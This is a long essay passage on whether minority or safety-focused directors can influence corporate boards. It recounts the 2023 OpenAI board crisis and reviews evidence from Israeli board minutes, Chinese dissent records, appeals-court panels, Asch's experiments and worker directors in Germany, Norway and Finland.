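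That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever doesn't know who approached whom. He was very unhappy with the idea and remembers Toner as the most supportive of the other directors. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The merger was a real alternative to bringing Altman back, but Toner had just praised Anthropic, a competitor, in print, so the proposal gave her critics an obvious reason to attack her.

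On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate. The directors refused to reinstate them and hired Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. They said in a statement that Altman's lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and the next morning. She described the talks as "directionally very bad" when he asked how they were going.

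Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and was willing to take anyone who wanted to join them. On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologized for his part in the firing. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever testified he wanted to save the company from destruction.

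Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined him. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman testified in court that he had been willing to "run back into the burning building", but only if the old board left and the new one "would work with me".

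In return, the outgoing directors got two concessions. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. The reporter Ronan Farrow says in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the directors who had fired Altman demanded the investigation as a condition of leaving.

### Why the majority gave way

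After the directors removed Altman and Brockman from the board, four members remained. When Sutskever changed sides, the other three still had a majority, but they gave up because holding out would have left them governing a company with almost no staff.

The employees' threat to resign was probably the strongest pressure. Microsoft's offer made it believable, because several hundred people can't easily resign on principle if they have nowhere to go. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and could put the whole team back to work within weeks. The offer also weakened the case for letting OpenAI collapse, because the same people would have built much the same models inside a listed company that OpenAI's nonprofit board didn't control.

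Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied at trial that he had demanded Altman's return. He said Microsoft was trying to stabilize OpenAI and made plans to hire its staff only as a precaution. But Altman wrote in a text to Murati that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that a proposed board lineup "doesn't work". If that is accurate, Nadella was helping to decide who would govern OpenAI, even if he never demanded Altman's return.

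Investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but one of them, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The firing put that sale at risk, so many of the people who signed the letter had a large financial reason to want Altman back, though that doesn't make the letter insincere. Sutskever also owned shares and testified that he hadn't worried about losing them.

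The board's limited explanation made all of this worse. Altman testified that the directors gave him little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026). Murati said that she pressed them for a fuller account and that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She said that her own complaints about Altman were entirely about management and that she had wanted him to remain chief executive.

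Toner blames Murati for much of the failure. She testified that Murati's complaints had been a significant factor in the decision, yet Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team so. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." In Toner's account, Murati wanted the board to make its decision look legitimate before she would support it, and didn't see that her support would have made it look legitimate.

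Both complaints have some merit. The directors' best evidence came from two executives, and publishing it would have exposed them. But the directors had apparently not secured Murati's public support before making her interim chief executive, and their whole plan depended on it. They had also done little to test the evidence. Sutskever had suggested in his memo that they talk to several named colleagues, and he knew of no attempt to do so. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. A proper inquiry would have taken longer and might have alerted Altman, when a change in one seat could have ended their majority.

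A detailed statement on the first day, signed by Murati and Sutskever, might have kept enough of the staff. Sutskever said he hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way", so the directors don't seem to have planned for a revolt.

The episode suggests that even a majority vote can fail when the people who can leave side with management. For a minority director, the support of senior researchers and of the company's main supplier of computing power may therefore matter as much as the votes of other directors. But conditions in 2023 were unusually bad for the board because one company was ready to hire all the employees, a share sale was weeks away, and the board had kept its reasons largely to itself. The directors had also taken the most disruptive step a board can take by removing the chief executive. Employees who threatened to leave over that might not have done so over a delayed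 model.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the promised investigation, and the law firm WilmerHale carried it out. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including Toner and McCauley, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also criticized the directors for moving quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI announced at the same time that Altman was rejoining the board.

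Toner and McCauley replied that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". In The Economist that May, they argued that AI companies can't be relied on to govern themselves under profit pressure. Taylor and Summers answered that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". Murati, who worked under him for longer, testified that after his return he continued to tell people what they wanted to hear.

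The two sides disagree less about safety than they seem to. Toner testified that the firing had no single cause but followed a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The blogger thezvi goes further in *OpenAI #12*, calling it a false narrative, spread largely by Altman's allies, that fears about AI drove the decision. So WilmerHale was probably right that no dangerous product triggered the firing. But the directors lost trust in Altman partly over what he had told them about safety reviews, and a board that can't trust those reports can't oversee safety, even if the current model is safe.

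The review was also a weaker concession than it must have seemed in November. The old directors had won an investigation but no right to publish its results, and by the time it ended they were no longer on the board to push for publication. OpenAI released no written report, though many employees and executives had expected one, according to Farrow's reporting in the New Yorker. Altman recalled that new directors were briefed orally, but someone involved disputed this. Zilis said she was most worried that the investigators hadn't told the public what really happened. Sutskever, however, had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers.

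Some insiders thought the new board knew less about safety than the old one. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". After the board fired Altman, he was reinstated as chief executive, and the two directors most associated with outside oversight of AI lost their seats.

### Microsoft's observer seat

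Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had little warning of the firing. On November 29, 2023, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a board observer. Dee Templeton, a Microsoft vice president, took the role.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, after less than eight months. It told OpenAI that the new board had made enough progress that an observer was no longer needed. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain were then examining the partnership, and the seat was awkward to explain to them. OpenAI said it would have no more observers and would instead brief its main partners and investors at regular meetings. This also ended a reported plan to offer Apple a similar seat.

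No public evidence shows that the observer changed any decision. The seat's obvious use was to keep Microsoft from being surprised again, though briefings could do much of that. Microsoft had been most influential during the five days when it had no place on the board. Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying. The computing contracts and investment that supported his claim were still in place after Templeton stopped attending.

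## What votes and minutes show about outsiders and lone dissenters

The public knows a lot about the fight over Altman because much of it came out in court. Most boards leave no such record, and companies rarely let outsiders read their minutes. But researchers have obtained complete minutes from a group of Israeli companies and individual directors' votes from Chinese ones. Others have used outside directors' share trades to infer what they know, or studied panels of judges, which are assigned largely at random. None of these bodies is much like an AI company, but the studies give a better idea than a single crisis can of how, and how often, one member changes an outcome.

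### Minutes from eleven Israeli boards

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, read a year of minutes from each of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held all or about half of the shares. The minutes, from 2007 to 2009, recorded who said what at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Schwartz-Ziv coded all 2,459 items by hand, noting whether the directors followed the chief executive's proposal, asked for more information or disagreed with one another in a vote.

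Directors almost always followed the proposal, rejecting it outright in 0.9% of decisions and partly in another 1.5%. On business matters, such as projects and investments, full and partial rejections together made up only 1% of decisions. Votes were split in 3.3% of cases. (The paper's abstract gives 3.3% as the rate of disagreement with the chief executive, but in the results it is the rate of split votes.) Managers offered the board more than one option only 1% of the time, so directors could usually only accept or refuse.

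These numbers make the deciding vote look even rarer than the earlier arithmetic did. If seven directors vote independently and split 3.3% of the time, each must back management about 99.5% of the time, and the chance that six of them divide three to three is roughly two in a million. Close votes are more common than that because real dissent clusters on contentious subjects, but a director will probably still wait a very long time to cast the deciding vote.

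Many important choices never reached a vote. About 61% of the items were updates that required no decision from the board. When one company had to replace a strategic partner, the chief executive kept the board informed about the negotiations, picked the new partner and then told the directors why. They didn't formally approve the choice, but they approved the legal papers two meetings later. An AI company could easily decide to release a model in the same way.

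Directors were more active before the vote. They asked for more information on 8% of issues, ranging from 1% to 21% depending on the company. They also took some initiative on about 8% of issues. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal.

Two of the companies asked their boards to approve expensive early-retirement plans. At one, a director asked about the cost, the chief executive gave a single figure without explaining what it included, and the board approved the plan almost at once. At the other, the directors got a detailed breakdown and still wanted to know which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire instead. They approved the plan only at the next meeting, once they had answers. Both plans passed, so a record of votes alone would not show this difference between the boards.

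The minutes also contain a fairly clear case of one director changing a decision. A company asked its board to approve the rules on which employees received cars. One director urged the others to examine the rules properly. They spent two meetings on them, compared them with those of other companies and wrote a new policy, which the company adopted. The issue was minor, and no executive seems to have cared much about the old policy, but the director needed only to raise the subject and keep the board discussing it.

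When executives cared about a decision, they could push back. Two boards wanted deep cuts to a proposed budget. One demanded a new budget, but the other approved the original after the chief executive said the board's interference came close to a vote of no confidence. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that directors who had argued for a minority view often voted with the majority. They may have changed their minds or seen no point in recording a losing vote.

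Boards were also tougher than they looked from outside. Four of the eleven companies had replaced their chief executives or were doing so, and at least two of those departures looked voluntary but weren't. In one case, the operating figures became so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. The directors eventually made it clear that the executive had to leave, though the public announcement thanked the executive for a significant contribution. The directors took many months to act, and the missing reports probably added to the delay.

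The Israeli directors were government appointees who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors at private companies to be more active. Minutes also omit whatever directors and executives settled in private. But earlier researchers who interviewed directors of large listed companies described similar habits, so the deference probably isn't limited to Israel or to state ownership.

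### Chinese directors who dissent in public

In 2004 China's securities regulator ordered listed companies to disclose how independent directors voted, including the names and opinions of those who dissented. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. They estimate that this happened at about 0.6% of board meetings. Only 5.9% of independent directors dissented even once. The dissenter was alone in 597 of the 859 cases.

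About 92% of the proposals that drew dissent passed anyway. Management or the controlling shareholders sponsored nearly every proposal, and independent directors typically held three of nine seats, so these directors could hardly have expected to win. It is unclear how many of the other 8% would have passed without the dissent.

Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies could not explain who dissented. On proposals that divided the independent directors, the average director dissented about a third of the time. A director ten years older than a colleague was 2.8 percentage points less likely to dissent. Directors in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than those in their second, which under Chinese rules was their last. Lawyers dissented most and the heads of other companies least. Directors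 who shared a university, home town or former employer with the company's leaders also dissented less, while those with more press coverage or more board seats elsewhere dissented more. By these measures, a director is most likely to dissent if they have a reputation outside the company, have no ties to its leaders and cannot serve another term.

Companies in the sample reappointed 44.6% of directors who dissented and 55.6% of their colleagues. Dissenters also left before the end of their term more often, at 10.7% against 7.1%. But over the next three years they gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues on the same board, mostly because dissenters who had been little known did better.

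That modest reward is in dispute. Du, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, studied the formal opinions that independent directors publish on major decisions, and found that directors who objected tended to lose directorships and got no long-run reward. They suggest that Chinese companies may prefer lax monitors. The two studies count different kinds of objection, so they could both be right, but a director would be unwise to object in the hope of advancing a career. Fear of penalties may motivate directors to object more than ambition does. According to *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, a later study in Management Science, Chinese directors voted against management more often after the regulator penalized one of their colleagues on another board for negligence.

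Dissenters usually lost the vote, but the press, investors, banks and the regulator reacted. News coverage of the company and the disputed issue rose to more than eight times its normal level on the day of the announcement. Share prices fell by 2% to 2.6%, banks lent less to the company over the following year, and the regulator almost always opened an investigation. In June 2004, three independent directors of Ha Ci voted against deals with its controlling shareholders. The regulator immediately began an investigation, named the dissent as the reason, and penalized both the company and its chairman. Some directors may have dissented because they already expected an investigation, so we can't attribute every penalty to dissent, though it probably made at least some of them come sooner.

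This is the strongest evidence that a director who loses the vote can still matter, but it depends on a rule that companies must publish their directors' votes. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic face no such rule, so a lone objection to a model release would normally stay in the minutes, where no journalist, lender or regulator would see it.

Another of the Chinese results suggests that directors had some influence before anyone voted. Second-term directors dissented more than others voting on the same proposal, but not in a comparison across companies. Jiang and colleagues think this is because managers hold back their worst proposals when many directors are willing to object. If so, the voting records understate what those directors achieved. The explanation is inferred indirectly from two sets of estimates, but this is one of the few attempts to measure the deterrent effect that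 supporters of minority seats hope for.

Dissent could also benefit the directors who stayed silent. When the regulator punished a company, it penalized about 44% of the independent directors, but only about 31% of those who had dissented. Directors who served alongside a dissenter seemed to be treated about as leniently, though the evidence for this is weaker. One objection may therefore have made the whole board look more diligent than it was, even when the proposal passed unchanged.

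### How much outside directors know

A director can only object to something they have heard about. Asking directors how well informed they are isn't very reliable, so Ravina and Sapienza (2010), in *What Do Independent Directors Know?*, looked at trades in their own company's shares, which US law requires executives and directors to report. If executives know much more than independent directors, the executives' purchases should be much more profitable.

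The data covered about 528,000 trades at 10,654 companies between 1986 and 2003. Shares that executives bought beat the market by an average of 12.10% over the next 180 trading days. Shares bought by independent directors of the same companies beat it by about 10%, which was 2.12 percentage points less than the executives' shares. Directors on the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, earned 1.89 points more than other independent directors. Independent directors also sold profitably ahead of sharp price falls, so they seem to have heard bad news before other investors did.

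This is better than the usual picture of directors kept in the dark. But only about half of the independent directors traded in a given year, and the others may have known less. Share prices also reflect a company's general prospects, which a director can pick up from sales figures and the mood of a meeting. Whether an AI model would help someone build a biological weapon is a narrower question, and the sales figures are no help with it. The committee result is the more encouraging one for a safety director, because it suggests that a job with regular access to detailed papers does improve what an outsider knows. (Companies may also put their better-informed directors on the committee in the first place.)

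The gap disappeared in companies where shareholders had the strongest rights. It was widest where they had the weakest, and executives' purchases in those companies beat the market by 21%. Outside directors therefore knew least, relative to managers, in the companies where shareholders most needed informed directors.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, asked whether outside directors' ignorance about a company does any harm. A struggling company may appoint more outsiders because it is struggling, so a simple comparison of companies would be misleading. The researchers therefore used US rules, adopted after accounting scandals in the early 2000s, that forced some companies to appoint more outside directors while others already had enough. Companies did better with more outsiders when information about the company was easy to get, and worse when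 it was hard to get.

Duchin and colleagues judged how hard it was to get information about a company by how many stock analysts followed it, how accurate their earnings forecasts were and how much the forecasts differed. In provisional figures from a 2007 draft covering 2,897 companies, a typical-sized increase in the share of outsiders (one standard deviation) went with a return on assets 1.6 percentage points higher where information was easy to get and 2.2 points lower where it was hard to get. On average the two effects canceled out, which may be why earlier researchers had found so little.

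Frontier AI companies look like firms where information is hard to get, since even their own staff often can't say what a new model can do. A safety appointee who knows the technology would have less trouble getting informed than a retired banker. But the study measured financial performance, and by that standard a director who delayed a lucrative but dangerous model would count as a failure. Its result is a good reason to worry about ignorant directors giving bad advice, but only weak evidence that outsiders make a company less safe.

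### Why a chief executive may tell a strict director less

Managers decide much of what reaches the board, and they may have good reason to tell a strict board less. Adams and Ferreira (2005) model this formally in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. Their chief executive prefers different projects from the ones shareholders want and likes being in charge. The board gives the chief executive advice, which is welcome, and also monitors, which here means imposing its own choice of project. It does both better when well informed, but it depends on the chief executive for much of its information.

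In the model, the chief executive has a piece of information that bears on the choice of project. Sometimes the board has it too; when it doesn't, the chief executive must decide whether to share it. The board then gathers some information of its own and chooses how closely to monitor, which sets the probability that it can impose its choice of project. A more independent board finds monitoring less burdensome, so it chooses a higher probability.

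A simplified version needs two more symbols, which are not in the paper. Let A be the value to the chief executive of the better advice that comes from sharing θ, and L the loss from being overruled. The board's chance of imposing its choice is π₀ if it doesn't know θ and π₁, which is higher, if it does. Advice is only useful to a chief executive who is still in charge, so sharing brings an expected gain of (1 − π₁)A. It also raises the chance of being overruled by π₁ − π₀, at an expected cost of (π₁ − π₀)L. The chief executive therefore shares the information only if

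(1 − π₁)A > (π₁ − π₀)L.

Suppose A is 2 and L is 5. With a friendly board, sharing information raises the chief executive's chance of being overruled from 10% to 20%. The expected gain is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the expected cost is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the chief executive shares it. With a strict board, sharing raises the chance from 20% to 60%. The expected gain falls to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the expected cost rises to 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the chief executive withholds it. The uninformed strict board then overrules the chief executive 20% of the time, the same rate as the friendly board, and gives worse advice.

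Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders are sometimes better off with a friendlier board. Another solution is to separate the people who advise from the people who can overrule, as some European countries do with two-tier boards. A committee can partly achieve this separation. Adams and Ferreira point out that part-time directors may not know what information they need, which limits the seemingly simpler solution of punishing a chief executive for withholding it. The same problem makes a director's legal right to inspect company records less useful.

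In the model, one director who can always be outvoted barely changes π, so a chief executive has little to lose by being frank with them and might get useful advice in return. A safety director with no power could therefore learn more from the chief executive than a safety majority would. But a lone director can pass the information to colleagues who have the votes, and the chief executive presumably knows it. The directors who complained that Altman hadn't kept them informed belonged to a board that could fire him and eventually did. That fits the model, though carelessness would explain several of the omissions just as well.

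*Biased Boards*, a later model, has a sharper cutoff when the board only reacts to what the chief executive reports. Communication works perfectly up to a certain level of disagreement between them and is worthless beyond it. Communication improves if the board can commit in advance to how it will respond. For an AI company, this favors setting release conditions before the test results come in, because staff then know what a bad result will lead to and have less reason to fear an improvised reaction. They would still be tempted to hide a result that would certainly stop a release.

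The evidence for this is mixed. If strict oversight made executives secretive, one might expect outside directors to be worst informed in well-governed companies, but Ravina and Sapienza found the opposite. However, their measure of governance counts restrictions on shareholders' rights, not how strict the directors are, so this is a weak test. The model also assumes that the chief executive controls the information. A director whom engineers trust enough to call directly has a lower c, so the chief executive's silence matters less.

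### One judge on a panel of three

Companies choose their directors, so it is hard to tell whether a director changed the board or the board picked someone who already suited it. US federal appeals courts largely avoid this problem because they assign judges to cases almost at random, usually in panels of three. Researchers can therefore compare panels that differ by one member and be fairly confident that nobody arranged the difference.

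In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller studied the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to government agencies. Until the Supreme Court abandoned it in 2024, the *Chevron* doctrine required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Sometimes this meant reaching a result that the panel's majority probably disliked, judging by the party of the presidents who had appointed them. In those cases, panels whose three judges came from the same party followed the doctrine only 33% of the time. When one judge came from the other party, they followed it 62% of the time.

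The lone judge couldn't outvote the majority, but Cross and Tiller argue that he or she could act as a whistleblower. A judge who disagrees can publish a dissent showing how the majority departed from the rule, which makes the full court or the Supreme Court more likely to step in. A majority that expects such a dissent has a reason to follow the rule, so the judge may never have to write it. Harry Edwards, then the court's chief judge, objected to studies of this kind and argued that judges of different parties persuade one another through ordinary discussion. Both explanations give the lone member influence, but only persuasion would work without an outside audience. The voting figures can't easily separate the two.

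Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin found a different effect in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (2010). They compared closely matched appeals decisions in 13 areas of law to see whether women judged differently from men, and whether men judged differently when a woman sat with them. They found no consistent effect in 12 of the areas. In the 13th, sex discrimination, women were about 10 percentage points more likely than men to side with the person alleging discrimination. Men who sat with a woman were 12 to 14 points more likely to do so than men on all-male panels.

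Boyd, Epstein and Martin think the male judges most likely treated a female colleague as someone with relevant knowledge, which would explain why the effect appeared in only one area. The men weren't breaking a rule that she could expose. A safety researcher on a company board might likewise be heard on dangerous capabilities and ignored on unrelated matters. That would be enough to influence safety choices, provided that dangerous capabilities are on the agenda.

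Much of this depends on conditions that a boardroom lacks. All three judges read the same file, which the opposing sides have prepared and tried to find flaws in, while directors read what managers send them, usually without anyone having prepared the case against it. Judges hold their posts for life, and their colleagues can't remove them. They have to decide the cases that reach them, whereas a board may never see a release decision. A judge also needs to persuade only one of two colleagues, but a director on a board of seven needs to persuade three of six.

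The whistleblowing effect could partly carry over to AI companies, because they publish safety rules. A director can't easily prove that a release is too dangerous, but can point out that the company promised to finish a certain test first and hasn't. This works best when the rules are definite. If a policy only requires that risks be "acceptable", the majority can say that they are, and the dissenter has no broken rule to point to. It also works only if the majority expects someone outside the boardroom to find out and care. Judges' dissents are public and a higher court can reverse the decision, whereas a director's dissent is confidential and the board can often amend the rule it was about to break.

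### One dissenter or two

The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on standing alone in a group. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), he described asking groups of male students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who answered alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. But in each group, all the students except one were working for Asch, and on most rounds they gave the same wrong answer aloud. The real subject, who answered near the end, went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of the subjects never did.

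Asch then gave the subject an ally, who answered before him and answered correctly. Subjects gave the wrong answer only a quarter as often. They also became much more independent when one member of the group disagreed with the majority by choosing a line that was even further off. The pressure seems to have come mostly from the group's unanimity.

A director with private doubts is more likely to voice them after another director has objected, even for a different reason. If one director complains that a release will cost too much, a colleague may find it easier to say that it is dangerous. A lone safety director might therefore help most by objecting first, since any silent skeptics would then have an ally. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that each additional director at a meeting made a split vote about 28% more likely. They attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating more people, but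 a larger group is also more likely to include someone willing to object first.

Asch's percentages don't apply to directors. His subjects were students who sat among strangers, had nothing at stake and could see the right answer. Directors know one another, may lose their seats for objecting and face questions with no obvious answer. When six experienced colleagues disagree with a seventh about a difficult technical risk, the seventh may be wrong, and giving way can be sensible rather than timid. Directors do sometimes dissent alone, as in about 70% of the disputed proposals in the Chinese records. But those directors were unusual, and we can't tell from the records how many others would have dissented with an ally.

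Asch also tried taking the ally away halfway through. When the ally joined the majority, subjects conformed nearly as often as if they had never had one. When the ally left the room, saying he had an appointment, subjects' errors increased less. A director who has found one supporter on the board should therefore worry more about that person changing sides than resigning, even though a resignation also removes a supporting vote.

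## Worker directors in Germany and the Nordic countries

German worker directors rarely have to dissent alone, because the workforce elects several at once and shareholders can't remove them. They are the best-studied kind of stakeholder director (one chosen by or for a group other than ordinary shareholders), and they are nearly always in the minority. Because European laws have given workers board seats at some companies but not at similar ones, economists can estimate the effects of those seats, which they can't do for the handful of safety seats at AI companies.

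### The German rules

Employees in Germany have a legal right, known as codetermination, to elect some of their company's directors. German companies have an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the executives, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Many company charters also require the supervisory board to approve large investments.

*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) summarizes the current German rules. Workers elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, and half of it at larger ones. At the larger companies, the chair, who generally represents the shareholders, can break a tie. A 1951 law gives workers half the seats with no casting vote against them, but only at coal, iron and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees.

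To win a vote, three worker directors on a board of nine need support from two of the six shareholder directors, while ten worker directors on a board of twenty need only one. If the shareholders' side stays united, it wins in both cases. By most accounts, however, supervisory boards usually decide unanimously. Worker directors may agree because they won concessions before the meeting or because they see no point in losing a vote.

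Worker directors have the same rights as other directors. Most are ordinary employees who also sit on the works council, an elected body with its own legal powers over matters such as working hours and dismissals. They therefore have sources inside the company that most outside directors lack.

### Companies founded on either side of August 1994

Companies with worker directors tend to be larger and older than those without, so simply comparing the two groups would reveal little about the effect of the seats. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020) used a political compromise to make a better comparison.

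Until 1994, nearly all German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the supervisory board, however small the company was. The governing coalition wanted to drop the rule for companies with up to 500 employees, and the opposition wanted to keep it. In late May they agreed to treat old and new companies differently. Existing stock corporations kept their worker directors permanently, but those incorporated on or after August 10, 1994, could not have any until they grew past 500 employees.

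Jäger and colleagues compared stock corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after it. The older group is also slightly older, of course, which could affect pay. They therefore measured the same age gap among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, and subtracted it:

effect = (older stock corporations − younger stock corporations) − (older LLCs − younger LLCs).

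If older stock corporations paid 3% more than younger ones, and older limited liability companies paid 2% more than younger ones, the estimated effect of worker directors would be 1%.

The method depends on founders not having delayed incorporating to avoid worker directors. Jäger and colleagues found no surge of new stock corporations after the cutoff, and the law had passed too quickly for many founders to plan around it. Older companies also couldn't escape the requirement by incorporating again. The reform changed who sat on boards. Among listed corporations with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29.9% of the seats at those founded before 1994 and 3.0% at those founded afterwards.

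The seats had almost no effect on pay. With limited liability companies as the second comparison, the estimated effect on average wages was 0.3% or 1.7%, depending on the statistical controls, with a standard error of about four percentage points. A more precise measure, which compares what companies pay similar workers, ruled out gains of more than about 4%. Pay within the companies didn't become more equal.

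Worker directors also made no clear difference to rent sharing, which is how much of a company's extra productivity reaches its workers' pay. In the younger stock corporations, 10% more output per worker went with about 0.7% higher pay. In those with worker directors, it went with about 0.8% higher pay, a difference well within the margin of error.

But supervisory boards don't normally set wages, so these results are only weak evidence that the directors lacked influence. Supervisory boards do consider large investments, so the findings on capital are more relevant to whether a minority can change a major decision.

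### How the capital estimate changed

Economists had long predicted that worker directors would discourage investment. Suppose a machine costs €100 and will bring in €120. If the owners expect workers to use their power on the board to claim a quarter of that €120 in higher wages, the owners will be left with €90 and won't buy the machine. Economists call this the hold-up problem. In 1979 Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers who gained control of a firm would begin "eating it up".

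The first version of the German study contradicted them. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) reported in a working paper that companies with worker directors had "about 40 to 50% larger fixed (long-term) capital stocks", meaning more buildings, equipment and other lasting assets, and that their output per worker was 16% to 21% higher.

The published article is much more cautious. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) write in the abstract that shared governance, "if anything, increases capital formation". By then they had shifted the focus to wages and used a smaller sample of companies that they could link to social security records. In the final manuscript, the estimated increases in fixed assets are still large, at 0.43 to 0.55 on a log scale (roughly 54% to 73%), but the standard errors are above 0.3, so the data are also compatible with a modest fall. The evidence of an increase is somewhat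 firmer for fixed assets per worker. The estimated gain in output per worker shrank to between 2% and 8%, with a standard error of more than 11 points.

The study is therefore good evidence against a collapse in investment but much weaker evidence for a large increase. The 40% to 50% figure, which its authors stopped emphasizing, is weak support for the claim that workers with a third of the seats can redirect a company's strategy. Even if the increase is real, it could have come from better communication between workers and managers, or from managers who wanted a larger company for their own benefit and found allies on the board.

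These were also mostly small companies. Fewer than 7% of the stock corporations founded after the reform reached 500 employees, and few were listed on a stock exchange.

### Norway: the seat and the kind of company that has one

In Norway, workers can demand a board seat once a company has 30 employees. Norwegian companies have a single board, as American ones do, so worker directors there are closer to daily decisions than those in Germany. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) followed about 1.5 million workers from 2004 to 2014.

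Board seats for workers are associated with higher and more stable pay. People who moved to a company with worker directors gained about 4% in pay compared with former colleagues who moved to another company without them. Those who moved the other way lost about 3%. When a company's output fell by 10%, wages fell by 0.9% at companies without worker directors and by 0.2% at companies with them.

Blandhol and colleagues then compared companies just above and just below 30 employees. The share with worker directors jumped at the threshold, but wages didn't. Wages also didn't change noticeably in the years after a company first gained a worker director. Companies with worker directors had better pay and security because they tend to be larger and have more union members. Once the researchers accounted for those differences, the seats made little or no difference.

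The same mistake is easy to make with AI companies. A company that gives a safety researcher a board seat may release models more carefully than its rivals, but its founders may have been more careful to begin with. There are too few such companies to run the Norwegian check.

### Finland: a seat that is mostly a voice

Finland passed a weaker law, but researchers found somewhat larger effects. From 1991, workers at companies with at least 150 employees had a right to representation in management, though each company could negotiate the form with its staff. If they couldn't agree, workers could claim a fifth of the places on a board or management group of the company's choosing. Even then, their representatives had no say in hiring or dismissing top managers.

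In a 1992 survey, 70% of Finnish companies with worker representation had chosen the less formal option of putting workers on the management team, where they could speak but almost never vote. This makes the Finnish reform the closest thing to a large test of what board observers can do.

*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared companies that had more than 150 employees in 1988 with those that had fewer, before and after the law. Output per worker rose by about 7% at the larger companies relative to the smaller ones. The share of workers who left each year for unemployment or other nonemployment fell by about two percentage points, or 14%. The number who left for other jobs did not clearly change, and average pay rose only slightly.

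Harju and colleagues think the gains came from better information. Managers heard about problems from people who did the work, and workers could check whether the company was really in trouble before accepting sacrifices. Finland was in a deep recession at the time, so layoffs were an unusually urgent subject, and the effect might be smaller in ordinary years.

The representatives didn't feel powerful. In 2020 Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 of them, about a fifth of those they approached. One told the researchers, "We can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided." Between 25% and 40% of those surveyed thought they could influence cooperation with management, working conditions or spending on staff wellbeing, but fewer than 5% thought they could affect strategy.

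The Finnish results suggest that a safety director may be useful just by attending board meetings, but may have little influence on strategy. Someone without a vote may still improve decisions by giving managers information they want and don't have. But managers welcome advice on how to run a factory much more than a warning not to release a profitable model.

### Why the effects are small

Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2021), in *What Does Codetermination Do?*, reviewed research on worker directors and concluded that they have zero or small positive effects on both workers and companies. The review also examined ten national reforms between the 1960s and 2010s and found no clear effect on wages, growth or strikes, though comparisons between whole countries are imprecise. An earlier survey collected 30 studies of German worker directors and company performance, of which 10 found a benefit, 11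 found no effect and 9 found harm.

Their first explanation is that the laws give workers very little authority. Workers usually get between 20% and 40% of the seats, so united shareholders can always outvote them. Surveys and interviews suggest that workers also have little informal influence on big decisions. Swedish managing directors described worker directors as completely inactive in discussions of strategy. Worker representatives in several countries said that managers made strategic decisions elsewhere and only then brought them to the board. In a similar case in the Israeli minutes, a chief executive chose a strategic partner before telling the directors why.

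Worker directors have more influence on subjects close to their jobs. They are most active when the board discusses working conditions, and in a Danish survey 55% said they had a reasonable or high degree of influence overall. But even on layoffs, which matter greatly to the employees who elect them, many said managers consulted them at length and then went ahead with the cuts.

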